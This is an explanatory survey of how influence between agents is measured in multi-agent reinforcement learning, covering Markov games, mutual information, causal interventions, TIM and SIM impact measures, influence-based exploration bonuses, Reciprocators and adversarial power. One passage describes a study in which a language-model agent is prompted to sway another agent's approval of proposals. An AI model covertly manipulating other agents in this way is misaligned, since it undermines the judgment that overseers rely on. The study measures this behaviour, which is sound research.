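# Measuring how much one agent influences another's outcomes, and what shared rewards hide

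## What it means for one agent to influence another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that observe a shared environment, act in it and learn from the rewards they receive. An agent may be a robot, a program, a language model or a person. Influence is the change that one agent's behaviour causes in another agent's actions, the states it encounters or its return, which is the total reward it receives. Engineers measure influence to decide which agents must plan together and to guide exploration during learning. People investigating a failure measure it to find out whose decision mattered.

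### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every time step, all agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously, and these choices form the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives a reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this model differs from the single-agent model only in replacing the one action with a tuple of actions and the one reward with a list of rewards.

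A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The return is the reward an agent collects over time. Some researchers discount it, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1, while others take the long-run average per step. The action value Q_j(s, a) is agent j's expected return after state s and joint action a, if all agents then follow their policies. Because Q_j depends on the whole joint action, we can test directly whether agent i influences agent j's return by changing only agent i's part of the joint action and checking whether Q_j changes. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024) build their measures on this test in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They work with average rewards, and because a plain sum of rewards over infinite time would diverge, they define the action value using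 each reward's difference from the average.

Rewards can be individual or shared. A shared reward is identical for every agent at every step. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) write this condition as R_i = R_j for all pairs of agents. Researchers call a game with shared rewards fully cooperative. Such a game has a joint policy that is best for every agent, whereas with individual rewards the best joint policy may differ between agents.

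Suppose every agent except agent 2 keeps its policy fixed. Garrido-Merchán shows that agent 2 then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the other agents' actions. The others can affect agent 2 only through those averages. This reduction fails during training, when all the policies change together.

Two very small games make the definitions concrete. Each has two agents and a single state, and each agent plays 0 or 1.

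| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | r1 = 2·a1 | r2 = a2 + 3·a1 |
| Game B | r1 = 5·a1 | r2 = a2 |

When agent 2 plays 1 in game A, it earns 1 if agent 1 plays 0 and 4 if agent 1 plays 1. In game B it earns 1 either way. Each game has only one state and the policies keep no memory, so an action has no later consequences. Switching agent 1's action therefore changes agent 2's action value only by the change in its immediate reward, which is 3 in game A and 0 in game B. Agent 2 has no effect on agent 1's reward in either game. Both agents do best by playing 1 in both games, so an observer who saw only the actions of two well-trained agents could not tell which game they were playing.

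### Influence on actions, on states and on returns

In Game A, agent 1 influences agent 2's return but not its behaviour or the state. Agent 2 prefers action 1 whatever agent 1 does, and the game has only one state.

Game B can be changed to show influence on actions alone. Suppose agent 2 always earns 1, moves second, and copies what it sees agent 1 do. Agent 1 then completely controls agent 2's action but has no effect on agent 2's return.

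One agent can also influence another's states without affecting its returns. In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a task called "secret-room", a 25 × 25 maze in which two agents earn a reward only by reaching the upper right room. One switch opens all three doors while an agent stands on it, and each of the three rooms on the right has a switch that opens only its own door. This makes six switch-door pairs through which one agent can change where the other can go, but only two of them affect the reward. The researchers tried two bonuses for influence during training. After 7,400 updates, a bonus based on influence over the other agent's movement was still equal across the three doors, while a bonus based on influence over its expected return was distinctly higher at the two useful pairs.

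### Contribution and coordination are something else

An agent's contribution is the part of the team's result that depends on it. In game B, agent 1 adds 5 to the sum of the two rewards by playing 1 instead of 0, but all 5 go to agent 1, so its contribution is large even though it has no influence on agent 2.

Coordination means that the agents' actions fit together, so that the joint result is better than uncoordinated choices would give. Influence can be strong where coordination fails. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which two agents with three actions each receive the same payoff:

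| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each agent strongly influences the other's payoff here. If both play 0 and one switches to 1, both payoffs fall from 10 to −20. An agent that learns on its own while its partner still tries all three actions at random gets an average payoff of −3.33 for action 0, −4.67 for action 1 and 1.33 for action 2, so it moves towards action 2. Two such learners settle on a payoff of 4 where 10 was available, because each agent's influence is large enough to give action 0 a poor average payoff even though it can lead to the best outcome.

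If a training method rewards agents for influence regardless of whether it helps, an agent can earn the reward by disrupting its teammates. *MAGIC* (2026), which presents a training method for cooperative teams, criticizes an earlier causal influence reward for not separating effects that help the task from large effects that harm it.

Agents can also coordinate without influencing each other's actions. Two drivers who keep to the right by convention are coordinating, though neither driver's choice on a given morning changes the other's.

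### Correlation, mutual information and intervention

Two agents' recorded actions can be correlated even if neither agent influences the other, because both may be reacting to the same state. Suppose the state is a fair coin toss that both agents see, and each plays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Their actions always match, although neither has any effect on the other.

Mutual information puts a number on such dependence. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

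I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

- Both agents follow the same coin: 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit.
- Each agent tosses a coin of its own: 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0 bits.

(With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.) One bit is the most mutual information that two yes-or-no actions can have, and the actions in the shared-coin case reach it even though neither agent influences the other. Mutual information can also be zero when one agent does influence another. If agent 1 in game A always plays 1, the mutual information between its action and agent 2's reward is zero because the action never varies, but agent 2's reward would fall by 3 if agent 1 switched actions.

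Conditional mutual information solves the problem in the coin example by holding a third variable, the coin, fixed. Once the coin is known, one agent's action does not help predict the other's. This works when the analyst knows and records everything that both agents react to, but records of behaviour often omit some of it.

In an intervention, the analyst sets agent 1's action from outside and leaves the rest of the system as it is. In the coin example, agent 2 still follows the coin, so it plays 1 with probability ½ whether the analyst sets agent 1's action to 0 or to 1. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by writing every state and action as a function of its causes and a random noise term. Intervening on an action replaces its function with a constant. The total causal effect of action x compared with action x* is the probability of an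 outcome when the analyst sets x, minus its probability when the analyst sets x*.

The running example is the treatment of sepsis, where an AI system proposes a treatment and a clinician may override it. One version of the clinician takes over whenever the patient is in a critical condition, whatever the AI system proposes. If the AI system also changes its proposals for critical patients, its proposals and the clinician's overrides will look closely linked in the hospital's records. Yet setting the current proposal by hand would not change the clinician's immediate decision. The AI system could still influence the clinician later, if a treatment it proposed went ahead and altered the patient's condition, and the clinician responded to that.

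A counterfactual action is one the agent did not take in a run that has already happened. Analysts use it to answer questions such as whether a patient would have recovered if the clinician had chosen otherwise. They infer the noise terms from the record and replay the run with one action changed. This requires assumptions as well as data. Suppose agent 2's action looks like a fair coin toss whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 may be ignoring agent 1, or it may toss a hidden coin, copying agent 1 on heads and doing the opposite on tails. No record of actions, and no experiment on agent 1's action, can distinguish these rules, but they imply different answers about what agent 2 would have done in a given run had agent 1 acted differently. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the noise terms are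 independent and push each variable in a consistent direction, which excludes the second rule.

Those assumptions also make it possible to split an effect by its route. In one simulated case, the treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with a probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI system at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation. A reader who saw only that figure might credit the drug with the whole effect. But if the original treatment at step 10 is kept, and the clinician and the AI system act afterwards as they would have after the override, the chance of success still rises by about 37.4 percentage points. Letting the new treatment also act on the patient adds about 44.6 points. So 45.6% of the effect runs through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's state.

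Researchers now run interventions of this kind on language models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compares runs in which one agent is prompted to influence another with baseline runs without that prompt, and records outcomes such as how often the second agent approves a proposal. The study distinguishes the effect of deploying an agent with such a prompt from the change in approval when the agent actually attempts influence. The experimenters control only the prompt, and an agent may attempt influence in the conversations where it is likely to work, so simply comparing conversations with and without attempts could mislead. The study therefore also reports an estimate that uses the assignment of the prompt to isolate the effect of the attempt.

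### Yes or no, a distribution, or a number

Once a researcher has decided which influence to look for, there remains the form of the answer. The coarsest is yes or no. A coordination graph has a point for each agent and an edge between agents whose actions need joint consideration; *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) credits the idea to Guestrin and colleagues in 2002 and notes that each state can have a graph of its own. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formal condition. A graph fits a joint action value if that value is a sum of terms, one per agent and one per edge:

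Q(s, a) = Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i) + Σ_(i,j) Q_ij(s, a_i, a_j)

The gain is computational. Twenty agents with five actions each have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions. Garrido-Merchán calculates that if the agents form a chain and each interacts only with its neighbours, 475 operations are enough to find the best joint action.

An edge marks a possible need for coordination, where two agents must choose their actions together. In game A, agent 2's value is 3·a1 + a2, which already splits into one term per agent, so the graph needs no edge even though agent 1 changes agent 2's return by 3. Pieroth and colleagues read coordination graphs more broadly, as a record of whose actions another agent's value depends on, and on that reading game A does get a link from agent 1 to agent 2. They add that strict independence often fails in practice. The graph then fills up with links and doesn't show which are strong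 and which are negligible.

Measuring influence between pairs of agents can also miss the influence of groups. If three agents earn a reward of 1 only when all of them play action 1, no sum of pairwise terms reproduces that reward. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that such cooperative problems exist, but notes that using edges that connect larger groups soon makes the search for the best joint action impractical. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), a study of moving agents, measures how much others restrict the actions open to an agent. It uses the term "coupled influence" for cases where a group restricts an agent although no member does so alone.

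At the other extreme, influence is a full probability distribution. Oliehoek and colleagues consider one agent and use the term "influence sources" for the outside variables that directly affect its part of the problem. The influence at a given step is the probability of each value of those sources, conditional on whatever in the agent's own history helps to predict them. The collection of these distributions over all steps is an influence point. Their central theorem is that an agent with its own local model and the influence point can compute an exact best response, meaning the policy that earns it the most reward against the others' fixed policies, without knowing anything else about the other agents. A later essay, *About ‘Influence’* (Oliehoek, Congeduti and colleagues, 2022), compares this to a waiter who must anticipate when the cook will have a dish ready but need not know how the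 cook prepares it.

In another of their examples, a satellite may compute a route for a Mars rover, and the rover has to predict when a route will arrive. Since a route never disappears once it exists, the only useful history is whether one has arrived and, if so, when. In game A the influence point is even smaller, just the probability p that agent 1 plays 1. Agent 2 then expects a2 + 3p and does best with action 1.

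Such a distribution keeps the timing and uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, but it is hard to compute. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and Oliehoek and colleagues concede that the exact calculation is intractable in general, so they use approximations learned from data. An influence point also describes the others' present policies without comparing them to alternatives. To learn how much agent 1 matters in game A, we have to compare p with some alternative p′ by calculating the difference, 3(p − p′).

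Pieroth and colleagues require only that a measure of agent i's influence on agent j be above zero exactly when, in some situation, changing i's action alone changes j's action value. They don't specify how large the measure should be because, they write, "there is no single quantity to express influence". Their total impact measurement (TIM) averages the largest change in j's action value that i's action could make.

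Numbers are easy to rank and put in a table, but they can hide whether an influence helps or harms. If agent 2's reward in game A were a2 − 3·a1, the largest change would still be 3, although agent 1 would now be doing harm. An average over states can also hide an influence that is decisive in only a few of them, so *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* computes conditional mutual information separately for each situation. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) does so for each dimension of the state, then counts a dimension as influenced only if the value exceeds a threshold. The result is again a yes or no, and it depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. It also matters whether the number measures influence on actions or on reward. A full bit of influence on the actions of the copying agent described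 earlier can be worth nothing to it, while agent 2 in game A can gain or lose 3 units of reward without changing its behaviour.

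## Measuring influence on another agent's expected return

To put a number on how much agent i can change agent j's return, we first have to settle when that number should be zero. Pieroth and colleagues adopt a condition that Guestrin and colleagues proposed in 2002. Split the agents into a group B and the rest, and write a_B and a_rest for their actions. In state s, agent j depends only on group B if

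Q_j(s, a_B, a_rest) = Q_j(s, a_B) for every joint action.

Once we know what the agents in B do, the other agents' actions at that moment don't change j's action value. If this holds in every state, j is independent of everyone outside B. Because the action value includes future rewards, the condition covers both immediate effects on j's reward and delayed effects through the state.

Engineers who know which agents interact directly can partly work out which agents can influence each other without any data. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats agents as points on a graph in which an action can directly change only the next states of nearby agents. It proves that influence travels at most one link per time step, so changing one agent's policy cannot affect the first two rewards of an agent three links away. Given enough time, influence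 can reach any agent connected by a path, which helps to explain why strict independence is rare. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a similar graph and works backwards in time to find the smallest set of agents whose information agent j needs to estimate its action value. Both methods require the graph in advance and identify agents without measuring how strong each one's influence is.

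Pieroth and colleagues aim to measure how strongly agents influence each other, without assuming they already know which agents influence which. They arrange the influence of every agent on every other in a table called an influence measurement function. As required in the previous section, the entry in row i and column j must be above zero exactly when i's action alone can change j's action value. The table has a state version, which covers a single state, and a total version, which covers all states. The definition works for both discounted and average rewards. They fill in the table using a quantity they call the impact sample.

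### The impact sample, TIM and SIM

The impact sample starts from a state s and a joint action a. Keep every other agent's action as it is, go through all of agent i's possible actions, and find agent j's action value for each. The impact sample is the highest of these values minus the lowest:

U_i→j(s, a) = max over a_i of Q_j(s, a_i, a_others) − min over a_i of Q_j(s, a_i, a_others)

The action that agent i really took drops out of the formula, because the maximum and minimum run over all of its options.

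Averaging the impact sample over the joint actions that the agents' policies produce in state s gives the state impact measurement, SIM. Averaging SIM over states, with each state weighted by the share of time d(s) that the agents spend there in the long run, gives the total impact measurement, TIM:

SIM_i→j(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) · U_i→j(s, a)

TIM_i→j = Σ_s d(s) · SIM_i→j(s)

If agent i can change agent j's action value by 100 in a state that occurs 1% of the time, and not at all in other states, SIM is 100 in that state but TIM is only 1.

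TIM is an average, over states and joint actions, of numbers that are never negative. Every state and joint action has positive weight, so the average is zero only if all the numbers are zero, and TIM therefore meets the requirement for an influence measurement function. Pieroth and colleagues guarantee these positive weights by assuming that each policy gives every action a positive probability, and that the agents can get from any state to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle.

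We can work out TIM by hand for games A and B from the previous section. Suppose that both agents choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. In game A, agent 2's reward is a2 + 3·a1, which averages 2. With only one state, agent 2's action value is just the difference from that average, a2 + 3·a1 − 2. If agent 2 plays 1, its action value is 2 when agent 1 plays 1 and −1 when agent 1 plays 0. If agent 2 plays 0, the values are 1 and −2. The range is 3 either way, so TIM is 3. The same calculation for every pair of agents gives the two impact matrices:

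| | On agent 1's return | On agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Game A: influence of agent 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Game A: influence of agent 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Game B: influence of agent 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Game B: influence of agent 2 | 0 | 1 |

The impact matrices differ between the two games even though well-trained agents act the same way in both, because the matrices also depend on what the agents would have earned from other actions. The entries for an agent's influence on its own return matter too. In game A, for example, agent 1 influences agent 2's return more than agent 2 itself does.

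### Reading the matrix by rows and by columns

Dividing each entry by its column's total gives shares that add up to 1, so column j shows what share of the influence on agent j's return comes from each agent. In game A, 75% of the influence on agent 2's return comes from agent 1 and 25% from agent 2 itself. These shares rank the agents by their influence on j, and Pieroth and colleagues suggest using such a ranking to decide which agents belong in j's coordination group.

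Dividing by row totals instead shows how agent i's influence is split among the agents. In game A, 40% of agent 1's influence is on itself and 60% is on agent 2. In a team that wants to maximize everyone's return, agent i should consider its effect on any agent that receives a large share of its influence before acting.

Row shares make sense only if the agents' rewards are on a common scale, whereas column shares stay the same when one agent's reward is measured in different units. Suppose we record agent 2's reward in game A in cents instead of dollars. The second column becomes 300 and 100, and its shares are still 75% and 25%. But agent 1's row becomes 2 and 300, so its apparent influence on agent 2 rises from 60% to more than 99% of the row.

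The argument for normalizing also has a small gap. Pieroth and colleagues assume that each agent's return depends on somebody's actions, possibly its own, and conclude that every row and column has a positive entry. The assumption guarantees this for columns but not for rows. If agent 2's actions affected nobody's reward, its row would contain only zeros, and normalizing it would mean dividing by zero.

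### Estimating TIM from experience

Analysts rarely know the true action values, so the agents have to learn them, and errors in the learned values carry over into TIM. Pieroth and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

|TIM − estimated TIM| ≤ 2 · max |Q_j − estimated Q_j|

The factor of 2 arises because the highest and lowest values can each be wrong by the largest error. Suppose agent i has two actions, each worth 2 to agent j, so i has no influence on j. If j has learned the values 2.05 and 1.95, each is off by 0.05, and the estimated impact is 0.1 instead of 0, which is the largest error the bound allows.

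The estimate itself is a running average. At each step, the algorithm computes the impact sample for the current state and joint action from the latest learned action values, and mixes it into the estimate ν:

ν_(t+1) = (1 − α_t) · ν_t + α_t · U_i→j(s_t, a_t)

With the step size α_t = 1/t, this is the ordinary mean of the samples. A step size that shrinks more slowly gives more weight to recent samples, which come from better-trained action values. The algorithm for agent j uses the state, j's own rewards and everyone's actions, so j can fill in its own column without seeing anyone else's rewards. Agent i, however, would need the other agents' action values to fill in its row.

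Pieroth and colleagues prove that ν converges under four conditions:

- The policies stay fixed and satisfy the assumptions about actions and states given above.
- The learned action values change continuously with the parameters of the model that represents them.
- Those parameters stay bounded and settle down as learning goes on.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move as far as it needs to from its starting point, while their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out.

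The influence estimate converges to the TIM of the learned action values. If learning converges to wrong values, the estimate may differ from the true TIM, but by no more than the bound allows.

Agents usually keep changing their policies, which breaks the first condition. The researchers prove that TIM and SIM are still continuous in the policies' parameters. They are continuous because the long-run share of time in each state, the action probabilities and the impact samples all change smoothly with the policies. An estimate therefore stays roughly right after a small policy update. The theorem doesn't establish how small the update has to be, and it doesn't guarantee that the running average stays accurate when agents learn quickly.

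### Testing the estimates where the true answer is known

The first experiment used an environment small enough for the researchers to calculate the true TIM and SIM. It had five agents, five states and two actions per agent, with random transition probabilities and rewards drawn between 0 and 2. To create independent agents, the researchers removed all delayed effects by making the next state's probabilities the same whatever the agents did. They then changed some agents' rewards so that certain other agents' actions did not affect them. Every agent could still affect its own return, and the researchers varied how many of the 20 possible links between different agents were present.

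Over 50 random seeds, the error fell steadily for every number of links, but environments with many links started with the largest errors and finished with the smallest. They started with the largest because every estimate began at 0.2, which is close to the correct value for a pair of independent agents. They finished with the smallest because errors in the action values affect independent agents differently. For independent agents, the range should be exactly zero, but any difference between two learned values makes it positive, so the errors cannot cancel out in an average. For a pair with a true impact of 3, errors in the action values push some samples up to 3.1 and others down to 2.9, so they largely cancel.

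This bias grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is about 1.13σ for two actions with equal true values and 2.33σ for five. A small positive entry in an estimated impact matrix is therefore weak evidence of influence. An entry larger than twice the biggest error in the action values would prove influence, but nobody knows the size of that error outside a test environment.

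The researchers also ran the estimates while the agents were learning with an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its value. The error still fell, but more slowly. They had chosen the learning rates for estimating TIM and SIM by testing 1,000 random settings in environments of the same kind and keeping those with the lowest final error, so these results are for a well-tuned method.

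### The coin game

In the second experiment, three agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid collecting coins. Each coin belonged to one of the agents, but any agent that picked it up received a reward of 1. Agent 2 lost 2 when agent 1 took one of its coins, and agent 3 lost 2 when either of the others took one of its coins. Agent 1 was never penalized. The agents trained independently and learned to collect every coin they could, whoever owned it.

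The average estimates over 10 seeds matched the penalties. Agent 1 had a high estimated impact on all three agents. Agent 2 had a high impact on itself and agent 3 but very little on agent 1, and agent 3 had a high impact mainly on itself. The algorithm had no information about the rules, so it had to infer this pattern from states, actions and rewards. The exact TIM in this game is unknown. Agent 3 has some real influence on agent 1, since it can block agent 1's path or take its coins first, and the experiment cannot separate that small influence from the upward bias found in the random environment.

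The convergence theorem does not cover this experiment either. The agents estimated their action values with deep neural networks, whose parameters may never settle. The step size for TIM was 1/√t, whose squares add up to infinity. The researchers also updated the estimate with the average of a batch of samples, which they found more stable than updating it one step at a time.

A 10 × 10 grid with coins has far too many states for a table of SIM values, so the researchers trained another neural network to predict the impact samples from the state. They then compared two positions:

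- Each agent stands beside another agent's coin: agent 1 beside agent 2's, agent 2 beside agent 3's, and agent 3 beside agent 1's.
- Each agent stands beside its own coin.

Agent 1's estimated impact on agent 2 was high in the first position and dropped sharply in the second, as did agent 2's estimated impact on agent 3. This makes sense because a penalty was one move away in the first position and further off in the second. The SIM estimates varied more between seeds than the TIM estimates did, so Pieroth and colleagues only compare the two positions and do not interpret the sizes of the numbers. Positions like these were also unlikely to arise in training, so the network had to generalize from others.

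### Comparing an action with the average

A range compares the best and the worst that agent i could do for agent j. Other researchers compare i's actual behaviour with its average behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this to help teams explore environments where rewards are rare. Each of their agents receives a shared team reward and its own curiosity bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited, and "expected return" here includes both.

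They first tried a measure based on information alone, and called the resulting method exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI). It uses the mutual information between agent 2's next state and agent 1's state and action, given agent 2's own state and action. During training, agent 1 receives a bonus proportional to

log [ p(s2′ | s, a) / p(s2′ | s2, a2) ]

where s2′ is agent 2's next state. The upper probability takes both agents into account, and the lower one only agent 2.

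Their second measure, Value of Interaction, replaces the probabilities with action values. It is the expected difference between agent 2's action value given both agents' states and actions, and the same value averaged over what agent 1 might have been doing at the time. The method built on it is exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI). Its bonus for agent 1 is proportional to

u2 + γ · [ 1 − p(s2′ | s2, a2) / p(s2′ | s, a) ] · V2(s′)

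where u2 is agent 2's curiosity bonus and V2(s′) is the return agent 2 can expect from the next state.

Suppose agent 2 gets through a door on 10% of its attempts overall, but always succeeds when agent 1 is on the switch. When agent 1 is there and agent 2 goes through, the EITI term is ln(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3, regardless of what is behind the door. In the EDTI bonus, the term in square brackets is 0.9, and it multiplies the value of the state agent 2 has reached. An empty room adds little value once the curiosity reward has faded, which is why only EDTI identified the useful switch-door pairs in the secret-room maze.

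EDTI's extra selectivity takes time to learn. In a simpler maze with one door and two switches, the EITI bonus picked out the switches within 100 updates and the EDTI bonus within 2,100, because EDTI has to learn values as well as probabilities. EITI did better in tasks where every interaction between the agents helped to earn the reward, and EDTI did better in the others. The researchers also tried adding agent 2's value to agent 1's reward, but this signal was noisy because agent 2's value also changes with its own exploration, which has nothing to do with agent 1.

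Unlike TIM, both methods need estimates of how likely each next state is. In the simpler maze, counting transitions in a table took 1.6 GB of memory per agent. Replacing the table with a small neural network cut memory use to well under a thousandth of that, but added some noise and slightly slowed learning.

Value of Interaction can miss influence because positive and negative differences can cancel. In game A, if agent 1 plays 0 and 1 equally often, agent 2's reward is 1.5 above the baseline when agent 1 plays 1 and 1.5 below it when agent 1 plays 0. The expected difference is 0, although agent 1 can change agent 2's reward by 3. Game A is therefore a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' claim that the measure is zero only when neither the other agent's transitions nor its rewards depend on agent 1. Their training method still works because it holds the baseline fixed while adjusting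 agent 1's policy, so actions that raise agent 2's return become more likely.

### Reciprocators

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, avoid the cancelling by keeping a separate number for each action. Their one-step value influence is agent j's action value for the joint action that occurred, minus its average over the actions that agent i's policy might have chosen in the same state:

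VI_i→j(s, a) = Q_j(s, a) − Σ_(a_i) π_i(a_i) · Q_j(s, a_i, a_others)

The result is positive if the action was better for j than i's usual behaviour and negative if it was worse. (Applied to an agent's influence on its own return, the formula gives the advantage used in COMA, a training method for teams.)

Zhou and colleagues use this number to build agents called Reciprocators, which return favours and injuries. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance with each partner, adding the partner's value influence on it and subtracting its own value influence on the partner. At each step, the Reciprocator receives a bonus equal to the existing balance times its current value influence on the partner. If the balance is 1.5, an action that puts the partner's expected return 1 above average brings a bonus of 1.5, and an action that puts it 1 below average brings a penalty of 1.5. If the balance is negative,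 the bonus favours actions that hurt the partner. A partner that maximizes its own return then learns that helping the Reciprocator increases that return.

One test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better in a single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per episode. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the learner −1.06. One opponent exploited the Reciprocator slightly, getting −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06, but it had learned how to influence other learners from thousands of earlier training runs. In a two-player version of the coin game, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins.

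Value influence and the impact sample can differ greatly for the same action. Value influence compares agent 2's return with its average under agent 1's usual behavior, while the impact sample measures how much agent 1's choice could change that return. If agent 1 in game A plays 1 with a probability of 99%, agent 2 receives 2.97 from agent 1 on average. When agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 receives 3, so the action's value influence is 0.03, but its impact sample is 3.

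This difference affected the Reciprocators in repeated prisoner's dilemmas played out step by step. A Reciprocator first taught an ordinary learner to cooperate. As the learner's behaviour became predictable, its value influence on the Reciprocator shrank towards 0, even though its cooperation was worth as much as before. The Reciprocator's bonus shrank too, and it began to defect and exploit the learner. The learner then defected more often, so its actions again differed from the average, and the bonus led the Reciprocator to cooperate again. Zhou and colleagues observed this cycle repeating. They partly guard against it by learning the baseline from many past episodes, so that a partner cannot shift it quickly.

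A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, has a similar structure. An agent's advantage is how much better a joint action turns out for it than the average in that state. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents the method's formula, which Duque and colleagues derived in 2025. The learning agent adds up its own past advantages, multiplies the sum by another agent's current advantage, and adds the result to its own current advantage. Here too, an agent that has done well has a reason to make the other do well. But the sum includes every gain the agent has made, whoever caused it, while a Reciprocator's balance is meant to count only what the partner caused.

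### Measuring only the possible harm

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, ask how badly one agent could hurt another by misbehaving for a single step. Their "1-step adversarial power" is agent j's expected return when everyone follows their policies, minus its expected return when agent i takes the action that is worst for j and then goes back to its policy. It covers the part of the range that lies below the average. For agent 1's influence on agent 2 in game A, the three measures compare as follows:

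| Probability that agent 1 plays 1 | Impact sample | Value influence of playing 1 | Value influence of playing 0 | Adversarial power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 2.97 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.03 | −2.97 | 2.97 |

An agent that almost always helps has a great deal of power in this sense because others have come to rely on it, while one that almost never helps has little help to withdraw. The impact sample is 3 in every row, so it can't distinguish these situations.

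Li and Dennis tried their measure in a simulated kitchen where two agents cook soups, one with only onions and the other with only tomatoes. They share one pot, and each has a private pot further away. Under the best plan, the agents make nine soups, but one of them uses the shared pot, where the other can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If they use only their private pots, they make eight soups without that risk. Agents trained only on the task earned a reward of 104.9, and the adversarial power over each of them, added up over an episode, was more than 200. When the researchers penalized power during training, the reward fell by about a tenth, to 94.4, and the power fell to between 75 and 90, which made the agents much less vulnerable to each other's mistakes.

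### What TIM leaves out

TIM measures how much agent i could affect agent j, whether or not it ever does. In the coin game, agent 1 could have a high SIM when it stops beside agent 2's coin, even if it leaves the coin alone, because it could still take it. This makes TIM useful for deciding which agents to watch or coordinate with. It is unsuitable for explaining who caused a loss, because an action that agent 1 takes once in a million steps counts as much as one it takes every time.

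TIM also has no sign to distinguish help from harm. Value influence has one, and so does a measure in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the agents' actions one at a time and credits each agent with the resulting change in its co-players' expected returns. But help and harm must be measured from a reference point, and the result can depend on which one is chosen. For example, an agent that always helps gets a value influence of 0, as we saw with the Reciprocators.

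A measure that only compares an agent's actions with each other cannot detect harm that every action causes equally. Li and Dennis give an example in which player 2 loses 10, 9 or 8 depending on its own choice, and player 1's choice makes no difference. Even if player 1's presence caused the whole loss, its adversarial power and TIM would both be 0. To detect such an effect, we would have to compare the game with one in which player 1 is absent.

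The measured influence depends on the size of the rewards. Li and Dennis also tested a version of their kitchen with chemicals in place of ingredients and a penalty of 100,000 if the wrong ones mixed and exploded. Under task-only training, the average power over the two agents rose from about 200 to roughly 140,000 and 242,000, with large variation between runs because the agents sometimes swapped roles. The layout and the possible mistake were the same as before, and only the penalty had changed. TIM would respond to such a penalty too, since it is also a difference between action values. This sensitivity is reasonable if the penalty reflects real harm, but designers often just pick a number that makes training work.

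Finally, TIM depends on the agents' current policies. Games A and B do not show this because their rewards are sums, so each agent's effect is the same whatever the other does. Suppose instead that agent 2's reward is 3·a1·a2. Agent 1 can then change it by 3 when agent 2 plays 1 and cannot change it when agent 2 plays 0. If agent 2 plays 1 with probability q, TIM is 3q, which is 1.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.03 when q is 0.01. Agent 2 can thus reduce agent 1's measured influence by changing its own behaviour, even if the rules and agent 1's policy stay the same. A low TIM may mean that agent 1 cannot affect agent 2, or only that agent 2 has learned to avoid situations where agent 1 can affect it.

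## Measuring influence by replacing one agent's whole policy

TIM changes one action and then lets every agent return to its policy, so it can miss effects that require a sustained change. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 if agent 2 stands on a switch for three steps in a row, and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 currently has a 1% chance of standing on it at each step. If we put agent 2 on the switch at the first step and then let it follow its policy, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. A single action matters more at later steps if agent 2 has been on the switch at every step before, but this is so rare that the average impact at each step is still one in ten thousand. If we instead give agent 2 a policy of always staying on the switch, agent 1 earns the reward every time.

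The influence point of Oliehoek and colleagues covers whole policies too, but only the ones the other agents have now.

### The Level of Influence

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare alternative policies to measure how much a partner's behaviour matters in a given setting. They wanted this measure because training an agent with many different partners prepares it for unfamiliar ones but takes a lot of computation. The extra training should help less on a highway, where a car mostly keeps to its lane whoever is around, than in a roundabout, where its progress depends on how the others drive.

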